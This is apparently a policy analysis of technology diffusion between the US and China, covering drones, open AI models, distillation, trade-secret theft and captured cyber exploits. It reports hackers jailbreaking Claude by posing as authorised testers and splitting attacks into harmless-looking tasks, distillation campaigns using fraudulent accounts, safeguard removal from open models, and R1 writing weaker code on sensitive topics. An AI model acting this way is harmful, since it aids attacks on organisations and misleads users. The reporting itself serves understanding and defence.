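Small quadcopters and most ground robots spread when countries buy the parts to build them. Their designs are not secret, so a state's access depends on whether it can get magnets, motors and batteries in large quantities. China can therefore slow an American drone maker by refusing to sell it batteries, but the United States has no comparable leverage over Chinese drone makers, except perhaps through advanced processors.

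Stealth fighters hardly spread by either route. China developed its own over two decades, with foreign help that mattered most at the start. Large armed drones fall in between, because a state can copy the airframe quickly but needs years to develop dependable sensors, data links and maintenance. For this reason the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among exporting countries, concentrates on large drones and missiles and largely excludes small quadcopters.

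These differences support the claim that the technology itself affects how fast it spreads, since quadcopter parts, robot designs and stealth data passed between the same two countries in the same years with very different results. Secrecy could explain some of the difference, because the United States guarded the F-22 far more closely than anyone guarded a hobby drone. But China still needed two decades to develop the J-20, even with the data that Chinese hackers stole, so for the most complex machines secrecy seems to have been a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of building them.

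## Artificial intelligence: publication, open models, talent and distillation

Much of the AI that passes between the United States and China does so legally. It is also easier to put to use than stolen weapons data. Chinese engineers with stolen data on American stealth fighters still had to learn how to build one, while a laboratory that downloads an AI model has far less work left to do.

### Papers and code

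New AI methods spread between the United States and China through papers and code, usually on the day that researchers post them. In 2017, for example, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, and Chinese laboratories could use it as freely as American ones. Reproducing a published result may still take months, because papers rarely describe the experiments that failed.

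ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* argued in 2023 that researchers could get close to the frontier of knowledge just by reading open publications. That was already becoming less true. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published that March, left out the model's size, hardware and training method.

An announcement can help rivals even when it leaves out technical details. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company revealed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for good ones, but it hid o1's raw reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that did about as well in mathematics. As with the F-117 in the Gulf War, rivals had learned that the effort was worthwhile. American officials suspect that DeepSeek also trained on OpenAI's outputs, so o1's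 example may not fully explain R1's performance.

Chinese researchers now contribute heavily to the shared literature. Stanford's 2026 AI Index credits China with 41 percent of top papers, according to Caixin Global (2026). American laboratories also learn from this work. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced a form of reinforcement learning that requires less computation. It compares a batch of answers to the same question, so it does not need a second model to estimate how good each answer should be. American universities and companies quickly adopted the method after DeepSeek's R1 model showed how well it worked.

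### What a downloader gets

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge, train it further on private data and remove unwanted behaviour. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid. A Chinese laboratory can likewise retrain an open American model to remove its safeguards.

An organisation that downloads an open model does not usually get the training data, the full training code or the people who know why earlier attempts failed. It can adapt the model but may be unable to build a better one. It also has to supply the computers to run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Quartz (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, which hold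 141 gigabytes each, and running the model requires additional memory. Moonshot itself ran short of computing capacity. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch, while planning to release the weights so that other organisations could host the model.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A military with enough chips can therefore use a fairly recent model without having its own AI laboratory.

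### Llama and DeepSeek in Chinese military work

Licences do little to stop military use of open models. In a June 2024 paper, researchers from several Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Science, described a chatbot called ChatBIT. They had built it by training a version of Meta's open-weight Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The paper did not show that Chinese units had used ChatBIT. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company could not withdraw copies already downloaded. When Reuters reported the work that November, Meta replied that a single outdated American model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI. Within days it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

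By 2025 the Chinese military had good domestic models available. That February the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a vehicle that it said could use DeepSeek's AI to carry out combat-support missions autonomously. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. These are the developers' own claims, and the system's assessments may have been poor despite their speed. DeepSeek also appears in military purchasing notices from 2025, which are better evidence that officers wanted the model.

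China developed DeepSeek's models itself, apart from whatever DeepSeek's engineers learned from American work. Open weights still help China's military because it can run the models on isolated networks. The developer of a closed model keeps more control over its use. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

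### Chinese models in American companies

Open weights also flow from China to the United States. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he described as good, fast and cheap. Price is a large part of the attraction. CAISI compared the cost of running DeepSeek's V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on seven benchmarks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more.

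Several federal agencies and state governments have banned DeepSeek's app from official devices, mainly because it sends data to China. A company that runs DeepSeek's model weights on American servers avoids that problem, but the model itself may still have flaws or biases.

### Researchers who change countries

Hiring, a form of transacting, can bring in know-how within weeks, though one recruit may know only part of a large project.

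The think tank MacroPolo used papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading conference, to track where top AI researchers work. In 2019, 59 percent of them worked in the United States and 11 percent in China. By 2022 the figures were 42 and 28 percent. A later study by the Carnegie Endowment found little sign that Chinese researchers were leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China's share seems to have grown mostly because more of its graduates never left. DeepSeek's team, which was largely trained in China, fits this pattern.

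A few returning researchers may still matter a great deal, because someone who has helped run a leading laboratory knows which expensive experiments are not worth repeating. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent, which made Yao its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

Companies recruit in the other direction too. In mid-2025, Meta announced the first eleven hires for its new superintelligence laboratory, and seven of them came from China. Chinese companies have also run laboratories in California. ChinaTalk notes that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, started in AI at one of them.

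### The files that Linwei Ding took

An employee can also leave with documents. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, Ding was also discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and setting up another Chinese company. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that defence lawyers argued the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret.

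In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge later overturned the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government or known that the theft would do so (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to the case (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

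The files described Google's own AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A company that already owned many chips could have benefited most. Its engineers could have seen which designs worked for Google and avoided some failures of their own. If the East German pattern holds, a large firm such as Huawei, which builds both chips and supercomputers, would have gained more from them than a start-up.

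The files Linwei Ding stole could not have supplied a factory able to make the chips, which Google orders from Taiwan, and much of the software would have needed rewriting for other hardware. Prosecutors also did not list the weights of any Google model among the stolen secrets, so Ding had no finished product to use or sell. He told investors that it was possible to build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and Business Today (2026) reports that prosecutors cited documents with plans to replicate and upgrade Google's platform. Like the plans of those who bought Khan's centrifuge drawings, these do not show that the technology could be reproduced.

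### How distillation works

To distil a strong "teacher" model into a "student", the student's developer collects questions in an area where the student is weak, such as programming. The teacher answers them, often showing its working, and the developer discards answers that are wrong or badly written. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to make it more likely to give the remaining answers. The developer tests the student and collects more answers from the teacher in the areas where the student still fails.

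In the simplest version, training minimises the loss *L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁), where *x* is the question, *yₜ* is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability the student assigns to that token given the question and the preceding tokens. With natural logarithms, a token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 0.9 adds 0.11. Training therefore makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's answer.

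A developer can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the selected token alone. Companies that sell access to their models show customers few or none of these probabilities, so outsiders have to train mainly on the text the models produce.

Distillation may require little text. In one project covered by a Reuters review published by AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and produced 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on whoever makes the next breakthrough. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for a difficult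 answer once and use it many times.

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to improve smaller models, including versions of Meta's Llama. With Llama, this transferred capabilities from a Chinese model to an American one, and R1's licence explicitly allowed such distillation.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. A laboratory that uses false accounts to get around these rules is taking the technology without permission, even if it pays for every answer. The law is less clear, since distillation is not itself illegal. Osmonbekov (2026) adds that existing American export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

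### The accusations of 2026

Complaints about Chinese distillation date to at least 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people with suspected links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service, as Just Security recounts. In February 2026 OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek and others of trying to "free-ride" on American technology, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Later that month, Anthropic published the first detailed counts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

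Anthropic described three campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories behind them bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' questions with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and other account data. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that it could use the scores to train its own model. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

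More accusations followed. Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba (Tom's Hardware), and the White House claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September, three American security agencies issued a joint warning that named six companies (Caixin Global, 2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026).

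| 2026 | Accuser | Company accused | Reported scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Anthropic |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Anthropic |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Anthropic |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, April to June | Tom's Hardware |
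| September | NSA, FBI and CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since late 2024 | Caixin Global |

Outsiders cannot easily check these numbers, because the account data belong to the American companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied when TechInformed covered the February claims. After the White House made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. At a private meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. By September, China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over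 sophisticated distillation attacks*).

Critics have also accused the American companies of hypocrisy, pointing to how Anthropic collected its own training data (Fortune, 2026). In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The three American agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. Anthropic made the weaker claim that Chinese advances depend on distillation "in significant part". Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason" in a remark quoted by Just Security. All three claims could be true if they apply to different laboratories.

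DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to distil R1 into smaller models, while MiniMax's 13 million are about 16 times that 800,000. Even all 16 million exchanges in the February report are a small part of what a large model learns from. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, over 400 times as many. This comparison understates the value of distilled answers, because developers use them late in training to teach the skills that customers pay for. But it does show that a laboratory needs a strong model of its own before distilled answers are much use.

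Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports the view of Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that distilled copies do not match the full capabilities of American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds his prediction that they may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation. If detection improves, whether Chinese laboratories keep pace or fall further behind will show how much they relied on distillation rather than their own research. Kimi K3 performed strongly five months after Anthropic exposed Moonshot's campaign, but this is evidence for the strength of Chinese research only if the White House is wrong to say that Moonshot distilled a newer Claude model.

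American and Chinese companies both have an interest in how much Chinese models are thought to owe to distillation. American companies want protection from cheaper competitors, and Anthropic has long supported export controls, while Chinese developers want credit for their engineering. The most convincing evidence would come from training the same model with and without outputs from American models, but the laboratories best placed to do this have little reason to publish the result.

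### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The lag has ranged from four to fourteen months. CAISI, using a different method, estimates a similar lag of eight months for V4 Pro.

CAISI borrowed its method from the design of school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question, and assumes that a model's chance of success depends only on the difference between its ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ. The probability of success is 1/(1 + *e*^(δ−θ)). CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, which implies that GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. If V4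 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of only about two months. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on familiar mathematics competitions, scoring 97 percent to GPT-5.5's 100 percent on one of them. On a programming benchmark that CAISI built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. CAISI is part of the US government and has a stake in the contest, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

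People who agree on the scores can still disagree about the lag. Suppose American models scored 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in September. The lag is eight months if counted from the January model, which the Chinese model has overtaken, and two months if counted from the July model, which it has not yet reached. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, recommends drawing a smooth line through the scores, which gives five months in this example. CAISI also fits lines to scores.

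Stanford's AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent. Earlier editions calculated this percentage from ratings on a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. If this edition did the same and the ratings were near 1,500, the gap would be about 40 rating points, and users would prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. Most people's questions are too easy to reveal differences between the best models, so the figure can be accurate even if the gap on hard tasks is large.

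China's position also no longer depends on one company. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it found the model only modestly better than DeepSeek's but noted that more Chinese developers were reaching the domestic frontier.

### From months to capability

How much better the leader's models are depends on both the lag and how fast those models are improving. The gap in capability is the yearly rate of progress multiplied by the lag in months and divided by twelve. Since reasoning models such as o1 appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, while models without that kind of reasoning have improved by 6 points a year.

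| Lag | Gap at 6 points a year | Gap at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 7 months | 3.5 points | 8.2 points |
| 14 months | 7.0 points | 16.3 points |

At the average lag of seven months, the faster rate of progress gives a gap of about 8 points, which Epoch AI says is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The slower rate gives less than half that. The gap in capability could therefore more than double because progress had sped up, even if a Chinese laboratory stayed seven months behind.

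The rate of progress may have risen again. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models in 2026 found an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months, which together imply progress of about 24 points a year. This is weak evidence, because dividing one average by the other gives only a rough rate. If progress is that fast, a seven-month lag now means a gap of 14 points.

### Models that laboratories hold back

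All these measurements compare models that the public can use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Laboratories also use new models internally before releasing them. If the best unreleased American model is three months ahead of the best released one, and Chinese laboratories release theirs immediately, a measured lag of seven months is really ten.

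Chinese laboratories may hold models back too, but they have more reason to release quickly because they compete for users with companies that are ahead of them. The extra American lead is therefore probably real, though nobody outside the laboratories can measure it.

Holding a model back also prevents rivals from distilling it, unless they gain access to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Secrecy also doesn't stop others from developing similar abilities themselves. Ruberry reports that in September 2026 Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Mythos in hacking ability. Anthropic had announced the Mythos Preview less than six months earlier.

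A restricted model can still give its owner's country a military advantage, because the developer can offer it to friendly agencies first. Those agencies then have only a few months to use it, whereas Maven took years to go from launch to acknowledged use in strikes.

### What an army needs besides a model

General-purpose models are trained mostly on public text and images, which contain little about how an enemy's newest radar behaves or how a particular headquarters writes its orders. Militaries have to collect this data themselves, and secrecy rules often keep one service from sharing it with another. ChatBIT's 100,000 dialogue records might teach a chatbot military vocabulary, but not how to recognise a camouflaged launcher.

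The model then has to fit the equipment. A headquarters can house the twenty or more chips that Kimi K3 needs, but a small drone cannot, and enemy jamming may cut the drone's link to headquarters. Distillation, whether or not it breaks anyone's rules, can transfer a few of a large model's skills to one small enough for a vehicle. Engineers still have to connect that small model to cameras, radios and weapons that other companies designed.

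A weapon takes longer to test than a chatbot. V4 Pro's weaker results on tests it had not seen should concern any military buyer, because an enemy will deliberately create situations that are new to the model. Trials therefore have to include decoys, smoke and false messages. An update can also change how a model behaves, so an army that wants each new release has to repeat much of the testing or accept the risk of skipping it.

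A rival's model is especially hard to trust. In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote insecure code more often when requests included subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. In one test, the share of answers with serious flaws rose from 19 to 27 percent when testers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of training. But a developer could plant such behaviour on purpose, and no current method of inspecting weights can rule that out.

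Officers must also learn when to overrule a model that their own side built. Ignoring its good recommendations wastes the money spent on it, but if officers approve every recommendation, the army will act on the model's errors. They can learn this only by working with the same system long enough to see it fail, which is difficult when a better model comes out every few months.

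## Cyber capabilities: captured exploits, vulnerability reports and AI agents

A state can give away a cyber weapon by using it. An exploit or spying program arrives on the victim's network as working code, so defenders who record it can copy it for free and use it against someone else, and the attacker may never find out. A missile, by contrast, explodes when it reaches its target, and the wreckage shows enemy engineers only part of its design.

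Defenders can also use what they have recorded to destroy the weapon's value. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. A government that captures a zero-day exploit can report the flaw to the maker, whose fix protects the government's own networks but makes the exploit useless to everyone. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use the exploit, which leaves its own computers open to attack by the exploit's original owner.

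Between August 2016 and April 2017, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the Equation Group, which researchers believe is a unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). By March 2017, Microsoft had fixed the flaw exploited by the most notorious tool. That May, the WannaCry ransomware used the tool to cripple computers around the world that lacked the fix. The United States later blamed North Korea for the attack.

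### Buckeye's American tools

Hackers linked to China had some of these tools before the leak. *Buckeye*, a May 2019 report by the American security company Symantec, covers the espionage group of that name, also known as APT3. Symantec did not name a country, but SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* notes that researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service.

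On 31 March 2016 Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a variant of an Equation Group backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access. The Shadow Brokers did not release that backdoor until more than a year later. Buckeye attacked a Belgian educational institution within an hour of the Hong Kong attack, and its tools later appeared in attacks in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam.

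Buckeye delivered the backdoor with its own tool, which exploited two Windows flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about. Leaked Equation Group tools also exploited one of the flaws. Buckeye discovered the other itself, adding to what it had taken. By September 2016, the group also had a version of the tool that worked on more types of computer.

How Buckeye got the American code is not known for certain. Symantec thinks the group most likely recorded an Equation Group attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tools from the recording. Buckeye never used the Equation Group's software for managing its tools, which suggests that it had only a few pieces. Symantec considered a badly secured American server or a disloyal insider less likely. According to Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, Symantec also said this was the first time it had seen attackers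 recover and reuse unknown tools that had been used against them. CERT-EU (2019), the European Union's computer emergency team, said only that it was unknown how Buckeye got the tools.

In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) raises another possibility, that a Chinese team found the flaw at about the same time as the NSA. Such coincidences are increasingly common because so many researchers study the same few products. A coincidence could explain the shared flaw, but not why Buckeye also had a variant of the Equation Group's backdoor.

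### A clone that its makers did not fully understand

The evidence of copying is stronger in a case that Itkin and Cohen (2021), two researchers at the Israeli company Check Point, described in *The Story of Jian*. They examined an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to APT31, another Chinese group. The exploit gave an intruder who was already inside a Windows computer full control of it. The American arms maker Lockheed Martin had caught the exploit and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in March 2017. Itkin and Cohen found that the exploit closely matched an Equation Group exploit from 2013, which the Shadow Brokers leaked a month after the fix.

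The two programs laid out their data in the same order, although other orders would have worked. They also shared arbitrary details, including a pair of characters that means nothing in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. One team had almost certainly copied the other, and several oddities suggest that the Chinese team did the copying. The Chinese version included instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The Equation Group's version had these instructions because it shared code with a related exploit that did work on Windows 2000. The Chinese programmers had also renumbered some settings but stopped halfway, which introduced an error, and a note in their code named the wrong kind of flaw.

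APT31's programmers therefore seem to have used an exploit that they did not fully understand. Unlike Khan's centrifuge drawings, an exploit contains its designers' discoveries in runnable form, so a copier needs their tacit knowledge only to repair or adapt it. The oldest date in the Chinese files is October 2014, and the complete tool dates from May 2015. If those dates are genuine (programmers can fake them), APT31 had a working tool within months and kept it for about two years.

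APT31 had copied details from two versions of the exploit, so Itkin and Cohen conclude that it had the actual files and not just recorded traffic. They suggest three ways it could have obtained them but could not tell which was right: during an American operation against a Chinese target, during an American operation on a foreign network that APT31 was also watching, or by breaking into the Equation Group's own servers.

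Researchers recognised both copies only because the Shadow Brokers had published the originals. Other Chinese groups may have copied American tools that never leaked, and American agencies may have copied Chinese ones, so two well-documented cases are weak evidence of how often this happens.

### China's rule on reporting flaws

Since September 2021, Chinese law has also required companies doing business in the country to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that the rule also bars researchers from publishing code that shows how to exploit a flaw, and generally from describing a flaw before a fix exists. The paper cites an average of nine days between report and fix in 2018 and 2019. At that pace, the ministry would know about a typical flaw for about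 a week before customers could protect themselves.

The ministry has to share the reports with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency centre. The centre runs its own database, whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security and a known military contractor. Officially, the partners use the data to protect their customers. Cary told The Record that this was like making American companies report flaws to the government's civilian cyber defence agency and then telling the CIA and the NSA to partner with that agency.

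The evidence that Chinese hackers use these reports is circumstantial, because none of it shows that a particular flaw used in an attack came from the ministry's database. The emergency centre published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that manufacturers are not getting the reports, because if they were, the centre should have published the flaws once they were fixed. One foreign company that obeyed the rule told them it received no reports from the database in return and far fewer reports from China than before. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more zero-days after the rule took effect and called the rule a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data.

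The evidence is better for an older database that the Ministry of State Security runs itself. The database usually publishes vulnerabilities promptly, and Moriuchi and Ladd (2017) studied the exceptions in *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*. They concluded that the ministry was probably withholding serious flaws while its hackers used them. The database's monthly reports stop in the month their study appeared.

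That database had 15 partner companies in 2016 and 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership rules that the partners must together employ at least 1,190 researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. This is fewer than two flaws per researcher, so the quotas do not look hard to meet. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, also concludes that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

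The reporting rule may also help China defend itself. Chinese security companies could learn to detect attacks on a flaw before the product's maker fixes it, although Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that these companies see all the reports. The rule matters to the United States because both countries use many of the same products, so a flaw reported in Beijing may also exist in an American factory. The rule falls between transacting and taking, because foreign companies hand over the information themselves but Chinese law requires them to.

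### Contractors, contests and brokers

The US and Chinese governments both buy exploits from private suppliers. DeSombre Bernsen compared the two markets using public data and interviews with about thirty experts, many of them anonymous and most from the United States and its close allies. The account of the Chinese market therefore relies more on second-hand information.

| | United States | China |
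|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Large defence companies, which pass work to small specialist firms | Large technology companies and small hacking firms, which often run operations too |
| Contests | About 2,000 people enter the main government-backed contest | The ten largest draw over 11,000 entrants each on average |
| Brokers | Common, with large mark-ups | Officials buy directly from many local firms and keep prices low |
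| Flaws that companies find | Reporting is voluntary | Companies must report to the state |
| Attitude to detection | Agencies pay heavily for stealth | Agencies accept more risk and keep using exposed exploits |

An exploit for a widely used product can take six to eighteen months of full-time work to develop. A former American official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who did not know the market might sell a flaw for $100,000, and that after several middlemen the government might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. Many small firms cannot sell directly because they lack security clearances or cannot afford the paperwork. American agencies must also put the flaws they buy through a review to decide whether to tell the software's maker. Google, Apple and Microsoft work against their own government by spending heavily to find and fix the flaws its agencies want to exploit.

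In 2018, China stopped its researchers from entering foreign hacking contests, and a domestic contest, the Tianfu Cup, began. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that leaked chats from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, include a discussion of asking the police ministry for zero-days found at the Cup. DeSombre Bernsen told the outlet that the contest was a likely source of flaws for the ministry.

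Chinese agencies also seem to share exploits more freely. In early January 2021 a Chinese group began using a flaw in Microsoft's email server software two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it to Microsoft. Several more Chinese groups were using it before Microsoft released a fix on 2 March, and a day later Chinese groups were exploiting it on a massive scale. DeSombre Bernsen and the experts interviewed see a pattern of elite teams getting a flaw first and weaker teams getting it later. A flaw that many teams use is more likely to be discovered, but exposure does Chinese agencies little harm.

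Chinese researchers still report software flaws to American companies. They supplied 27 percent of the flaws reported to the reward programmes of Apple, Google's Android and Microsoft between 2017 and 2023. American policy, too, has reduced this reporting. Cary and Del Rosso cite research showing that some Chinese companies reported far fewer flaws after Washington put them on a trade blacklist.

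### What a cyber force needs besides exploits

Copying an exploit is much easier than building an organisation that can use it. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) argues that a cyber force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organisational structure. A captured exploit provides only one of these. People matter most, and they include linguists, lawyers and analysts as well as programmers. The infrastructure includes servers for running operations and test networks for rehearsing them.

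More than 40 states had publicly set up military cyber commands by 2022. But Nakayama (2023), in a review of Smeets's book *No shortcuts*, notes that only a few states, including the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, actively conduct cyber operations. The rest have adopted the idea of a cyber command more than the capability. Kirisci and Haskologlu (2025) argue that a professional military can be decisive, because even a well-funded force may lack coordination and foresight.

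The Chinese campaign known as Volt Typhoon shows how much patient hackers who understand a network can do without rare exploits. *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the campaign as part of an effort to gain lasting access to American infrastructure before a crisis. In 2024 American agencies said the hackers had stayed in some networks for at least five years, mostly by using administrative tools already installed there.

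### How cyber forces spread between states

Waltz's theory implies that states should build cyber forces in response to threats, and some evidence supports this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities* found that states that had suffered cyberattacks set up military cyber units in 9.8 percent of cases, compared with 3.1 percent for states that had not. Richer countries are both more tempting targets and better able to afford such units, which could account for part of the difference.

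Kostyuk (2024), in *Allies and diffusion of state military cybercapacity*, argues that threats alone cannot explain when states began to develop military cyber capacity. In data from 2000 to 2018, alliances explained the timing more consistently. A state with cyber capacity has reason to help an ally that has none, since an intruder in the ally's networks may find shared secrets there. The ally accepts because building capacity alone would be harder, and because it fears that its partners might otherwise abandon it in a conventional war. Kostyuk and Sidorova (2024), in *Role of International Organizations and Formal Alliances in the Global Diffusion*, extend the argument to the spread of national cybersecurity strategies.

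Smeets expects much less from allies. He warns in *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons* that states will have to rely on themselves as they put their cyber commands to work. The two arguments are compatible if they apply to different stages. Kostyuk measured when states started building capacity, which allies can encourage with advice, training and joint exercises. Smeets writes about weapons, which are harder to share because each extra user of an exploit makes it more likely that a victim will capture it or get the flaw fixed.

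Neither explanation is much help in understanding how capability passes between the United States and China, which are not allies and both built cyber forces long ago. Kostyuk's does help to explain how American methods reach American partners, whose networks then give Chinese defenders more places to capture those methods.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by an AI agent

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which described hackers who had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. The hackers pretended to work for a security company doing authorised tests and split the attacks into tasks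 that each looked harmless.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. If staff time were the only limit, the same team could then run five to ten times as many operations. But the hackers succeeded against only a small number of their targets. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to verify its account.

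The hackers relied mainly on ordinary, freely available security tools, so the campaign needed few rare exploits. They also did not need to copy an American model, because they could access one by lying about who they were. Anthropic closed their accounts in response.

### Restricting the most capable models

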